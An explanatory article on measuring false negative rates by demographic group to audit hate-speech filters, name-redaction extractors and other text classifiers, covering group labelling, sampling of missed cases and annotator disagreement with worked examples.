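# False negative rates by group as a fairness check for text classifiers and extractors

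## What a false negative is, and who bears its cost

A false negative, or miss, is a true case that a test or computer system fails to recognise, such as a pregnancy that a test doesn't detect or a hateful post that a moderation filter doesn't flag. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all true cases that the system misses. Auditors who check text-processing software for fairness compute this rate separately for each demographic group, because a system that does well on average can still miss a much larger share of cases in some groups than in others. For example, a filter may catch most abuse of one religious minority but miss much of the abuse of another, and a tool that masks names in medical records may leave rare surnames visible more often than common ones.

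Any yes/no decision can turn out in four ways. The table shows them for an invented filter that reads 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful.

| | Filter flags the post | Filter does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hateful (a true case)** | True positive (TP): 80 | False negative (FN), a miss: 20 |
| **Not hateful** | False positive (FP), a false alarm: 45 | True negative (TN): 855 |

The rates that matter here follow directly from the four counts:

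$$\text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP} = \frac{20}{100} = 20\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{FN + TP} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%$$

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \frac{45}{900} = 5\%$$

Recall, which some authors call the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the system finds, so it always equals one minus the FNR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts that are not true cases but that the system flags anyway. FNR and FPR have no texts in common: the filter's FNR depends only on the 100 hateful posts, its FPR only on the 900 others. Suppose that 50 of the hateful posts attack people in group A and 50 attack people in group B, and that the filter misses 5 of the posts against A and 15 of the posts against B. The FNR is then 10% for A and 30% for B, whatever happens to the harmless posts. (Most filters compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so an operator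 can usually buy fewer misses at the price of more false alarms.)

### Classifiers and extractors

The invented filter is a classifier, so it labels a whole text as "hateful" or "not hateful". An extractor finds and marks items inside a text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, freely downloadable extractor for personal details. In its example, the model takes a two-sentence text containing Ben Morgan's name, street address and phone number, and replaces each of these details with a labelled placeholder.

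An extractor is a classifier that runs on every token (a word or piece of a word). Privacy Filter, for example, estimates how likely each of 33 labels is for every token. One label means "background". The other 32 mark the beginning, inside or end of an item, or an item one token long, in eight categories such as private persons, addresses and account numbers. A decoding step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels and joins neighbouring tokens into items. However, an auditor counts names, not tokens, as the true cases, and one document can contain forty names.

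The FNR can be calculated for extractors because it requires only the list of names that the tool should have found. The FPR would require a count of the non-names on a page, which nobody can give, so developers usually report precision instead, which is the share of marked items that were correct.

Names can be hard to find because some are also ordinary words. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, give the example of "Will", which a tool must remove when it is a man's name and keep when it is a verb. They built bc2, a program that strips names and other hints of race from police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from reports redacted this way, and prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In tests on real police reports, 3.3% of the narratives still contained a name, a mention of race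 or a description of skin colour after redaction. This measure is strict because one leftover makes the whole narrative a failure, even if the narrative is 10,000 words long. Counting the same errors name by name would normally give a much smaller figure, so two published miss rates are comparable only if both count the same unit.

### Author, target and person named

A demographic group can be connected to a text in three ways. Its members may have written the text, or the text may target them or name them. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) makes a similar distinction between bias in speaking about someone, to someone and as someone. A target differs slightly from an addressee, though, because a post can attack a group without addressing any of its members.

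Datasets differ in how they connect a text to a group. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020) introduced a collection of tweets with the demographic attributes of their authors. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, use posts labeled with the groups each post is "directed at or about". In one of their examples, the writer mentions being Chinese and having dark skin, and praises friendships across races in Singapore. The post is harmless and carries the label "Asian", and its author belongs to the group it is about. Another example, a remark that women and non-white people face disadvantages in hiring, carries six of the seven group labels.

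Whether an error harms someone depends on their connection to the text. When a filter misses a hateful post, the post stays up and harms its target, while its author goes unpunished. Gupta and colleagues treat moderation as a good for the people under attack, so gaps in false negative rates between groups can be a matter of distributive justice.

When an extractor misses a name, the harm falls on the person named. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) treats leaks of direct identifiers, such as a patient's name or telephone number, as the most damaging kind, because they identify the person on their own. In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reidentified dozens of private individuals from search data in which an automatic detector had missed their names. There is no reason to expect such misses to fall evenly,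 and De Bourcy and colleagues warn that their model may more often miss names that are rare in its training data or follow unfamiliar conventions. In race-blind charging, a missed name does a different kind of harm, since the police and the prosecutor's office already know who the suspect is. It gives the prosecutor deciding whether to charge a clue to the suspect's race, which that prosecutor should not have. It is unclear how often such a clue would change a charging decision, and Walia and colleagues call the evidence on racial bias in charging mixed.

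When a filter wrongly removes a harmless post, it silences the author. The group the post was about may also lose something if its members wanted to read it.

As a working rule, an auditor should compare false negative rates when a flag protects or benefits the people whose treatment is in question, because a miss deprives them of something. When a flag burdens them, false alarms harm them, so the auditor should compare false positive rates. The same reasoning holds outside text processing. Gupta and colleagues give the examples of lending, where rejecting a creditworthy applicant may be the worse error for society, and of predicting reoffending, where the worse error is flagging someone who would not have reoffended.

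An audit of a moderation filter needs both rates. The auditor sorts hateful posts by target to measure misses, and harmless posts by author to measure false alarms. Mixing these up produces a number that looks like a fairness result but measures something else. If the FNR is higher for hateful posts *written by* members of group B, the filter is lenient towards B's hateful authors, which harms the people they attack, who may belong to any group.

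In some tasks, neither kind of error is worse than the other. Gupta and colleagues study software that only identifies which group a post is about, before anyone judges whether the post is hateful. Mistaking a post about Latinos for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so they compare overall accuracy between groups without prioritizing either kind of error.

### When the false alarm does the harm

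Detectors of machine-written text are a clear example of the FPR case. When a teacher uses one to check an essay, a false positive means accusing a student who did the work of using a chatbot. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. None of the essays were machine-written, so the only possible error was a false positive, and the corpus cannot be used to calculate an FNR.

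The essay data recorded each student's gender, race or ethnicity, and whether they were still learning English or economically disadvantaged. A raw comparison between groups could mislead because these attributes overlap and essays also differ in length and in how predictable their wording is. Stowe and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for each detector, with all four attributes, essay length and a measure of predictability as inputs. They counted an attribute's effect as meaningful only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and the attribute accounted for more than 5% of the regression's explanatory power.

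Of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute, 12 passed. Most pointed in no consistent direction, except that most detectors were more likely to call English learners' essays machine-written, and for four detectors this effect passed both tests. Race and gender seemed to matter little until the team split the essays into 16 subgroups. Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White English learners. Part of that contrast may be due to sample size, since the corpus has 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, and a small group needs a larger difference to reach significance.

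An earlier test, by Liang and colleagues in 2023, reported that seven detectors did much worse on non-native writers, but Stowe and colleagues note that it used only 179 student essays. The larger study supports the direction of that result but suggests the effect is smaller. On a separate benchmark that mixed human and machine text, two of the four detectors with a clear effect against English learners ranked texts worse than chance. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 detectors, gave learners and other students average scores that differed by only 0.001. Across all the detectors, the more accurate ones tended to show less measured bias, though the correlation was moderate (about −0.49).

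Replacing the software with people might not help. Three expert annotators showed no significant bias on any of the four attributes, but their accuracy ranged from 45% to 53%, no better than guessing, and three people are too few for a firm conclusion.

### When a positive is a benefit

In recruitment, applicants want the software to flag them as suitable, and the harmful error is passing over a suitable person, so the FNR is again the right check. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that recognise a person's occupation from an online biography, which a recruiting tool must do before it can suggest candidates. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, trained classifiers on them, and compared recall for women and men within each occupation.

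The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognised women in it relative to men. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the type of classifier. Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" lowered it only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also proved that such a gap worsens an existing imbalance when the minority gender in an occupation has the lower recall. That gender's share of the people the software correctly recognises must then be smaller than its share of the occupation. Suppose women make up 20% of a profession, and the software recognises 60% of the women and 75% of the men. Out of 1,000 people, it finds 120 women and 600 men, so women make up about 17% of the pool a recruiter sees.

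Recent work on résumé screening by large language models is more mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, changing the names to suggest different races, ethnicities or Indian castes while keeping the qualifications the same, and found little or no bias in any of the models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate and selected demographic groups at different rates, occasionally favouring historically marginalised candidates. Neither result is an FNR by group, which can be calculated only if someone knows which applicants were suitable. Castleman names the lack of this knowledge as a main obstacle to auditing these tools from outside.

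### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The standard way to turn these comparisons into a fairness condition comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write $Y = 1$ for a true case, $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a flag, and $A$ for the group, coded 0 or 1. **Equal opportunity** holds when the system recognises true cases at the same rate in every group:

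$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=1\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=1\}$$

Each side of the equation is one group's recall, so the condition amounts to equal FNRs. The invented filter fails it, with a recall of 90% for posts against group A and 70% for posts against group B. **Equalized odds** is stricter. It also requires the system to flag texts that are *not* true cases at the same rate in every group, which means equal FNRs and equal FPRs together:

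$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=y\}, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Both conditions compare people only with others who have the same true label. Hardt and colleagues chose this over demographic parity, a simpler rule that requires the system to flag the same share of every group regardless of the truth. They objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages matched. They also objected that even a flawless system would break the rule when groups differ in their base rate, the share of true cases among them. For example, if hateful posts make up a larger share of the posts about group B than of the posts about group A, a filter that removed all the hateful posts and only those would remove a larger share of the posts about B.

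When groups are compared only on examples with the same true label, a perfectly accurate system always passes. Developers have a reason to improve a system that fails because it is accurate only for the majority.

Hardt and colleagues usually think of $Y = 1$ as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion, and equal opportunity protects people only if the auditor codes the labels that way. If the auditor of an essay detector codes "machine-written" as the positive, equal opportunity ensures that cheats in every group are equally likely to be caught, but it does nothing for honest students. Coding "human-written" as the positive makes a false accusation a false negative, so equal opportunity then requires that honest students in every group be equally likely to have their work classified correctly.

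## Choosing the groups and finding the cases the system missed

Equal opportunity compares groups on their true cases only. To test for it, an auditor has to know three things about each text: which group it concerns, whether it is a true case, and whether the system flagged it. The system's log records only the last of these. People or other software have to determine the other two, and their mistakes can hide a gap between groups or make one appear where none exists.

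### Where group labels come from

Asking people is the most direct way to learn which group they belong to. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, call self-reports the gold standard for race and ethnicity, but many people leave the question blank, often not at random. LinkedIn has answers from about 6% of its US members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. The company's researchers tried to correct for who had chosen to respond. Their corrected estimates got the direction of a disparity right but did not reliably show its size.

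Institutional records can be wrong even when they look more complete, because a form may lack the right box or an official may have ticked one without asking. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. In Scotland, poor ethnicity records in the health service hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsies and Travellers.

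Self-reports describe authors and people named in documents, but they don't show whom a post attacks, so someone has to read the text to identify the target. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used dataset of such judgments, now known as Civil Comments. Crowd workers rated 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that might drive someone out of a discussion. For 450,000 of them, the workers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" Human readers catch references that a keyword search could miss, such as a mention of people who believe in no god that doesn't use the word "atheist".

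These labels record which groups a comment mentions, whether or not it attacks them. A comment that defends gay people but insults a senator counts as toxic in the row for gay people. The FNR from that row measures how often a filter misses toxic comments that mention gay people, which may differ from how often it misses attacks on them. The raters also chose from a fixed list of identities. Because models preselected some of the comments to make identity mentions frequent, the labelled comments are not a random sample of what people wrote.

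| Identity mentioned | Comments | Share toxic | Toxic comments (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | 144,390 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.03% | 6,686 |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.68% | 7,309 |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% | 3,121 |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% | 532 |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% | 294 |

Only the last column matters for an FNR. Even in a collection this large, the rate for comments mentioning heterosexual people would be calculated from fewer than 300 true cases.

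When auditors can't ask people which group they belong to, they often guess from names. Name tools rely on the group a society usually associates with a name, and that association is much stronger for some groups than for others. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, checked such tools against the self-descriptions of 19,924 people who had published social science articles. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but for 13% of Chinese men and 43% of Chinese women. It was wrong for every non-binary author because it has no category for them. The best tool for race and ethnicity misclassified fewer than 10% of White authors and at least 55% of Black authors.

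Better software would not fix all of this, because a masculine Chinese name and a feminine one can both become "Zhang, Wei" when spelled in Latin letters. The people a tool recognises are also not typical of their group. Lockhart and colleagues found that the accuracy of the race and ethnicity tool varied with the education of an author's parents, and that the effect ran in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors.

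Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, ran a similar test on 11,999 marathon runners. NamSor, the most accurate of their three tools, failed for 12.8% of runners from Asia and 0.4% of those from Europe.

Dialect detectors rely on the wording of the text itself. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) introduced the detector that many later studies of African American English use. According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), it learned from 60 million tweets and their locations, and it estimates how likely a tweet is to belong to each of four varieties of English. Dialect is only loosely tied to race, since many African Americans don't write in African American English and some people who do are not African American. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) cites a test in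 which the detector identified African American users with an AUC of 0.729. This means it ranked a randomly chosen African American user above a randomly chosen other user about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking the detector's matches by hand removes false matches but can't recover the users it missed.

Language detection can wrongly remove messages even earlier, because many projects start by discarding every message that isn't in English. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) gives two messages in African American English that a popular language identifier classified as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, so a project that used it as a filter would discard them before the audit.

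Finally, an auditor can combine several clues. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), multiplies how common a surname is within each group by the group's share of the person's neighbourhood:

$$\Pr(\text{group} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto \Pr(\text{surname} \mid \text{group}) \times \Pr(\text{group} \mid \text{place})$$

The result is a probability for each group. Wastvedt and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups in the United States, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. BISG also needs a table of surnames by race, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone would mislead, since the one for Asian Americans includes "Lee", but most Florida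 voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore adjusts for where each group lives, and its accuracy came close to BISG's.

### How wrong group labels shrink a gap

The invented filter misses 10% of hateful posts about group A and 30% of those about group B. Suppose it receives 1,000 hateful posts about each group, and the labeller puts a random 20% of each group's posts in the wrong row.

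| | Really about A | Really about B | Misses | Measured FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 800 | 200 | 80 + 60 = 140 | 14% |
| **Row B** | 200 | 800 | 20 + 240 = 260 | 26% |

The measured gap is 12 percentage points, although the true gap is 20. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of posts in each row that belong in the other, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - w_A - w_B) = 20 \times (1 - 0.2 - 0.2) = 12$$

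Chasalow and colleagues proved that the common practice of assigning each person to the most likely group shrinks the measured gap between groups, even if the probabilities behind the assignment are exactly right.

Errors in assigning posts to groups distort the results for small groups most. If 900 hateful posts are about A and 100 are about B, a 10% error rate puts 90 posts about A into B's row, alongside the 90 that belong there. B's measured FNR drops from 30% to 20%, and the gap falls to just under 10 points.

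All this assumes that the misplaced posts are no easier or harder for the filter than the rest of their group's posts. An audit of a name-masking tool would break that assumption if it inferred people's ethnicity from the same names the tool has to find. The tool may miss an unusual name, and the labeller may assign the same name to the wrong group. The measured gap could then be either too large or too small.

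If the errors are random and the auditor knows how common they are, perhaps from a subsample of people who reported their own group, the correction is a division: 12 / 0.6 = 20. Wastvedt and colleagues offer a more general method, which starts from probabilities. Each true case counts towards every group in proportion to its probability $p_i$ of belonging there:

$$\text{FNR}_W = \frac{\sum_i p_i \times \text{miss}_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

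where the sums run over all true cases and $\text{miss}_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In the example, posts in row B have an 80% chance of being about B, and posts in row A have a 20% chance. The weighted FNR for B is (0.8 × 260 + 0.2 × 140) / 1,000 = 23.6%, which is even further from the true 30% than the 26% in the table. Weighting works by itself only if posts with the same probability are equally likely to be missed whatever their true group, and here they are not.

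Wastvedt and colleagues therefore derived the remaining bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{(1 - \text{FNR}_W)\,\text{FNR}\,\varepsilon - \text{FNR}_W\,(1 - \text{FNR})\,\varepsilon'}{\Pr(\text{group B} \mid \text{true case})}$$

Here FNR is the aggregate rate, 20% in the example. $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the probabilities overstate B's share of the missed posts, and $\varepsilon'$ is the same for the posts that the filter caught. The missed posts have an average probability of 0.59, but 75% of them are about B, so $\varepsilon$ is −0.16. For the caught posts, $\varepsilon'$ is +0.04. The formula gives a bias of −6.4 points, and subtracting it from 23.6% gives the true 30%.

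An auditor rarely knows $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of values and reporting the resulting range of FNRs. In most of their simulations, this bias mattered less than ordinary sampling error, particularly for small groups. Using probabilities also has the advantage that nobody has to assign a race to an individual. LinkedIn's system computes the probabilities when needed, encrypts them immediately, and deletes them after adding up the totals.

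### Texts with no group label

Some texts will have no usable group label, and dropping them can hide the highest false negative rate in the audit. Suppose an audit has 400 true cases about group A, 400 about group B and 200 that nobody could assign to either, and the filter misses 40, 120 and 100 of them respectively. The FNR is 10% for A, 30% for B and 50% for the unassigned texts. Dropping the unassigned texts lowers the aggregate FNR from 26% to 20%.

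That row could even reverse the comparison. If its 100 misses all belonged to A and its 100 caught cases all belonged to B, the FNR would be 28% for A and 24% for B. A split this extreme is unlikely, but readers can judge the risk only if the report gives the row's size and FNR.

Stricter standards for labels leave more people unlabelled. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of wrong labels fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners lost their labels. Since NamSor performed worst on Asian names, dropping the unlabelled runners would probably remove Asian runners more often than others.

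A missing identity label can also mean either that raters found no identity in the text or that nobody looked for one. In Civil Comments, raters checked 450,000 comments for identities but not the other 1.35 million or so. An auditor should separate the unchecked comments from those in which raters found no identity, because the unchecked ones may mention any group.

### Natural texts and templates

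Natural texts, such as real posts or medical notes, show how a system performs in use. But texts about different groups also differ in other ways. If people attack group A mostly with slurs and group B mostly with insinuations, a filter may miss more of the abuse of B because insinuations are harder to detect. That gap would leave people in group B less well protected, but it wouldn't show that the filter reacts to the mention of B.

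A template test holds the wording constant. The auditor writes a sentence that is hateful whichever group it names, inserts each group in turn, and checks whether the result changes. HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech filters, consists largely of such sentences. The auditor knows the true labels in advance, and every group gets equally difficult texts, but the sentences may not resemble anything people actually write.

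Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, on template sentences and real comments. The template set had 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, built around 50 identity terms. Toxic examples in this set rarely scored below harmless ones, so there was little sign of misses for any group. Perspective performed worse on real comments, with larger differences between groups, although the groups with the worst results on the templates also tended to have the worst results on real comments.

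Templates also made a fix look more effective than it was. Perspective's developers had added training data to stop the classifier from treating words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity. On a measure of false alarms where 1 is perfect, the template score for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Scores on short real comments improved too, but the old and new versions of the classifier differed much less across real comments of all lengths.

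A template can test only the features its author thought to vary. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) signalled race to 19 language models through names and through dialect. Dialect produced far more consistent bias than names did, with 18 of the 19 models rating texts in African American English as more toxic. A test that swapped only the names would have missed most of this bias. Natural texts are better for estimating how many people a system fails, and templates are more useful afterwards, for finding out why.

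### Finding misses among unflagged texts

Every true case in a log of flagged texts is one that the filter caught, so an FNR calculated from the log would be zero for every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which decision-makers learn outcomes only for the people they accept. A gap calculated from accepted people doesn't measure the gap among those rejected, and tuning a policy to reduce the measured gap can make it smaller while the actual gap remains.

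The remedy is to draw a random sample of the unflagged texts and have people label it. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 900 true cases among the flagged texts, and 99,000 texts went unflagged. The auditor samples 1,000 of these, and annotators find 4 true cases. Scaling up gives

$$\text{misses} \approx \frac{4}{1{,}000} \times 99{,}000 = 396, \qquad \text{FNR} \approx \frac{396}{396 + 900} \approx 31\%$$

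This estimate is based on four texts, each representing 99. A 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from about 108 to 1,011, so the FNR could be between roughly 11% and 53%. Comparing groups is even harder, because the four texts have to be split between the groups. At this rate, an auditor would need about 25,000 unflagged texts labelled to find 100 misses.

The filter's own scores can make the labelling more efficient. Misses are often most common just below the threshold, so it pays to sample more heavily there, provided that the auditor weights the results back afterwards. Say that 5,000 of the unflagged texts scored just below the threshold and 94,000 scored lower:

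| Score | Unflagged texts | Sampled | True cases found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 200 | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| Lower | 94,000 | 800 | 1 | 117.5 | 117.5 |

The total is about 418 misses, which gives an FNR of about 32%. An auditor who forgot the weights would scale up the 13 true cases found in 1,000 texts to 1,287 misses and report an FNR of 59%. The weighted estimate of the number of misses has a standard error over a quarter smaller than the estimate from a simple random sample of the same size.

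The low-scoring texts still need a large enough sample. If a filter doesn't detect the slurs used against one group, it will give that abuse very low scores, and an auditor who looks only near the threshold will conclude that the group is well protected. In the example, the single true case found among the low scores adds more than 100 misses to the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer would move the FNR by several percentage points.

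Published datasets often oversample without weighting back. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had a language model screen 77,603 Arabic YouTube comments for sexism. The model marked 16.8% of them as sexist, but marked comments made up 41.9% of the sample sent to annotators. This gave the annotators enough sexist comments to work with, and keeping many unmarked comments let the dataset include sexism the model had missed. To estimate an FNR for the whole pool, however, an auditor would have to weight each unmarked comment about 3.6 times as heavily as each marked one. Without that adjustment, the estimated FNR would be too low for a filter that tends to miss the same kinds of comments as the screening model.

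### When annotators get the labels wrong

The labels can be wrong, and more often for one group than for another. In the first example, the invented filter missed 15 of the 50 hateful posts about B. Suppose that annotators overlook 10 of those 15 because the abuse is too subtle for them as well as for the filter. Those 10 posts no longer count as true cases, so the audit finds 5 misses in 40 cases, an FNR of 12.5%, and the gap between B and A almost disappears.

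*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from annotators who belong to the targeted group with ratings from annotators who don't. For content targeting Asians, outsiders gave lower ratings and more often missed harm that members recognised. For content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher ratings than members did. A single pool of annotators can therefore label too few texts as true cases for one group and too many for another.

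Annotators who misread a dialect can add false cases to the set. Suppose members of B often write about their own group in a dialect that annotators don't know, and the annotators mark ten harmless posts as hateful. If the filter correctly leaves all ten alone, each counts as a miss, and B's FNR rises from 30% to 25 / 60, or 42%. If the filter learned from similar labels and flags all ten, each counts as a success, and the FNR falls to 15 / 60, or 25%, even though the filter is silencing people for harmless posts.

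*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the main evidence on African American English. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when they were told its likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the labelling. Davidson and colleagues found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more of it in African American English. An audit that relied on such annotators would contain both errors from the examples above.

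Replacing the annotators with language models does not solve the problem, because the 19 models consistently rated the dialect as more toxic. It may also make errors harder to see, because if the annotating model and the filter misjudge the same texts, their agreement will look like accuracy.

Even random label errors can distort a comparison between groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, flipped up to 30% of the labels in several test sets, including Civil Comments, without changing the models. They looked mainly at calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Measured calibration changed more for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset, and other measures showed a similar pattern. Real annotators don't err at random, so these experiments show how sensitive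 the measures are to label errors rather than how wrong a typical audit is.

FNRs are especially sensitive to labeling mistakes when true cases are rare. For example, a filter might have an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5% for two groups of 1,000 posts each, one with 100 hateful posts and the other with 20. If 1% of all the labels are flipped at random, most of the flipped labels belong to harmless posts that the filter rightly left alone, and these now count as misses. The measured FNR rises to about 26% for the first group and 45% for the second, a gap of almost 19 points even though the filter's true FNR is the same for both. Random mistakes in group labels, by contrast, shrink a real gap.

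The same arithmetic applies to the sample of unflagged texts. If annotators wrongly marked 4 of the 1,000 texts as hateful, in addition to the 4 real cases, the estimated FNR would rise from 31% to 47%. Every text marked as hateful in such a sample is therefore worth reading a second time, which takes little work because there are so few.

### When annotators disagree

Some wrong labels are mistakes, but often there is no agreed right answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators could label a post as hate speech or as offensive. They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. For 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive. If an audit counts only hate speech as a true case, a single annotator's vote can decide whether such a post counts toward the FNR.

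A majority vote produces a label, but the majority may include nobody from the group under attack. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of that group are usually best placed to judge, since they bear the harm and are likely to have relevant experience. Their model predicts which group a text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. Adding information about annotators' demographics and online experiences reduced its average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That error is too large for the predictions to replace real annotators, but an auditor could use them to choose which texts to send to members of the target group.

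*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) went further in a study of emotion detection by taking its reference labels for 875 tweets only from annotators in the African American English-speaking community. This removes outsiders' misreadings, but people in the same group also disagree, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out for texts containing slurs. An auditor therefore still needs several annotators from each group and should keep their individual votes.

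Bazaid and Zubiaga did keep them. Three native speakers labelled each of the 6,731 comments in their final dataset, with a different trio for Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Annotators had to be nationals of the relevant country who were born there and still lived there. The researchers adopted this rule after a pilot with looser criteria produced sharply divergent labels. Even so, the annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator labelled about a third of the comments sexist, while another labelled more than half that way. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because every annotator got at least 95% of the clear-cut test items right.

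The rule for combining annotators' labels greatly affects how many comments count as true cases. All three annotators called 24.3% of the comments sexist, at least two called 42.3% sexist, and at least one called 58.4% sexist. Systems also miss disputed comments more often. Smaller models that the researchers had trained on the data missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, and 31% to 56% of those that only two did. If annotators disagree more often about abuse aimed at one group, that alone will raise the group's FNR under majority voting.

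The researchers also trained models on the annotators' disagreement, either by predicting the share of annotators who called a comment sexist or by predicting each annotator's vote separately. Neither approach clearly changed how well the models matched the majority label. Training on vote shares brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. No model reliably predicted which comments people would dispute, so finding those comments still requires asking several people.

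An auditor who has the individual votes can calculate each group's FNR under three rules, counting a text as a true case if all, most or any of the annotators labeled it as one. A gap between groups that appears under all three rules doesn't depend on how the votes were combined. If the gap appears only when a single vote is enough, the next step is to read the disputed texts and see who cast those votes.

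## Computing the rate for each group

Once each text has a group label, a true label and the system's decision beside it, computing the FNRs takes six steps.

1. Fix the threshold. For a filter already in use, take the one its operator uses. Otherwise choose one before seeing any group's results, and keep it for every group.
2. Keep only the true cases and set the harmless texts aside.
3. Split the true cases by group. A post that attacks two groups belongs in both rows, so the rows can add up to more than the total.
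4. Count the misses in each group.
5. Divide each group's misses by its true cases. If some texts stand for many others, as in a weighted sample of unflagged posts, add up the weights instead of the texts.
6. Report the counts beside the rates.

Researchers testing an undeployed classifier have to pick the threshold themselves. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, compared three versions of a classifier for toxic comments. For each version, they set the threshold at the score where the FPR and FNR were equal on a general set of comments, then applied that threshold to sentences about particular groups.

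From here on, the invented filter faces a larger and less even set of posts:

| Group | True cases | Misses | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| **B** | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The counts let readers see how much a single error would change each rate. One more miss would raise B's FNR by one percentage point and A's by about a tenth of a point. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, reports a more extreme case involving false alarms. The system wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe items whose language it couldn't identify (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 safe items in English (8.7%), a gap of 8 percentage points. One fewer false alarm in the first group would have lowered its rate to 8.3%, slightly below the rate for English.

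### Putting the gap into one number

Readers can compare two rates by eye. With twenty groups they need a summary, and auditors use several:

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | One group's FNR minus another's | 40 − 10 = 30 points |
| Ratio | One group's FNR divided by another's | 40 / 10 = 4 |
| Largest pairwise gap | Highest FNR minus lowest FNR | 30 points |
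| Worst group's rate | Highest FNR | 40% |
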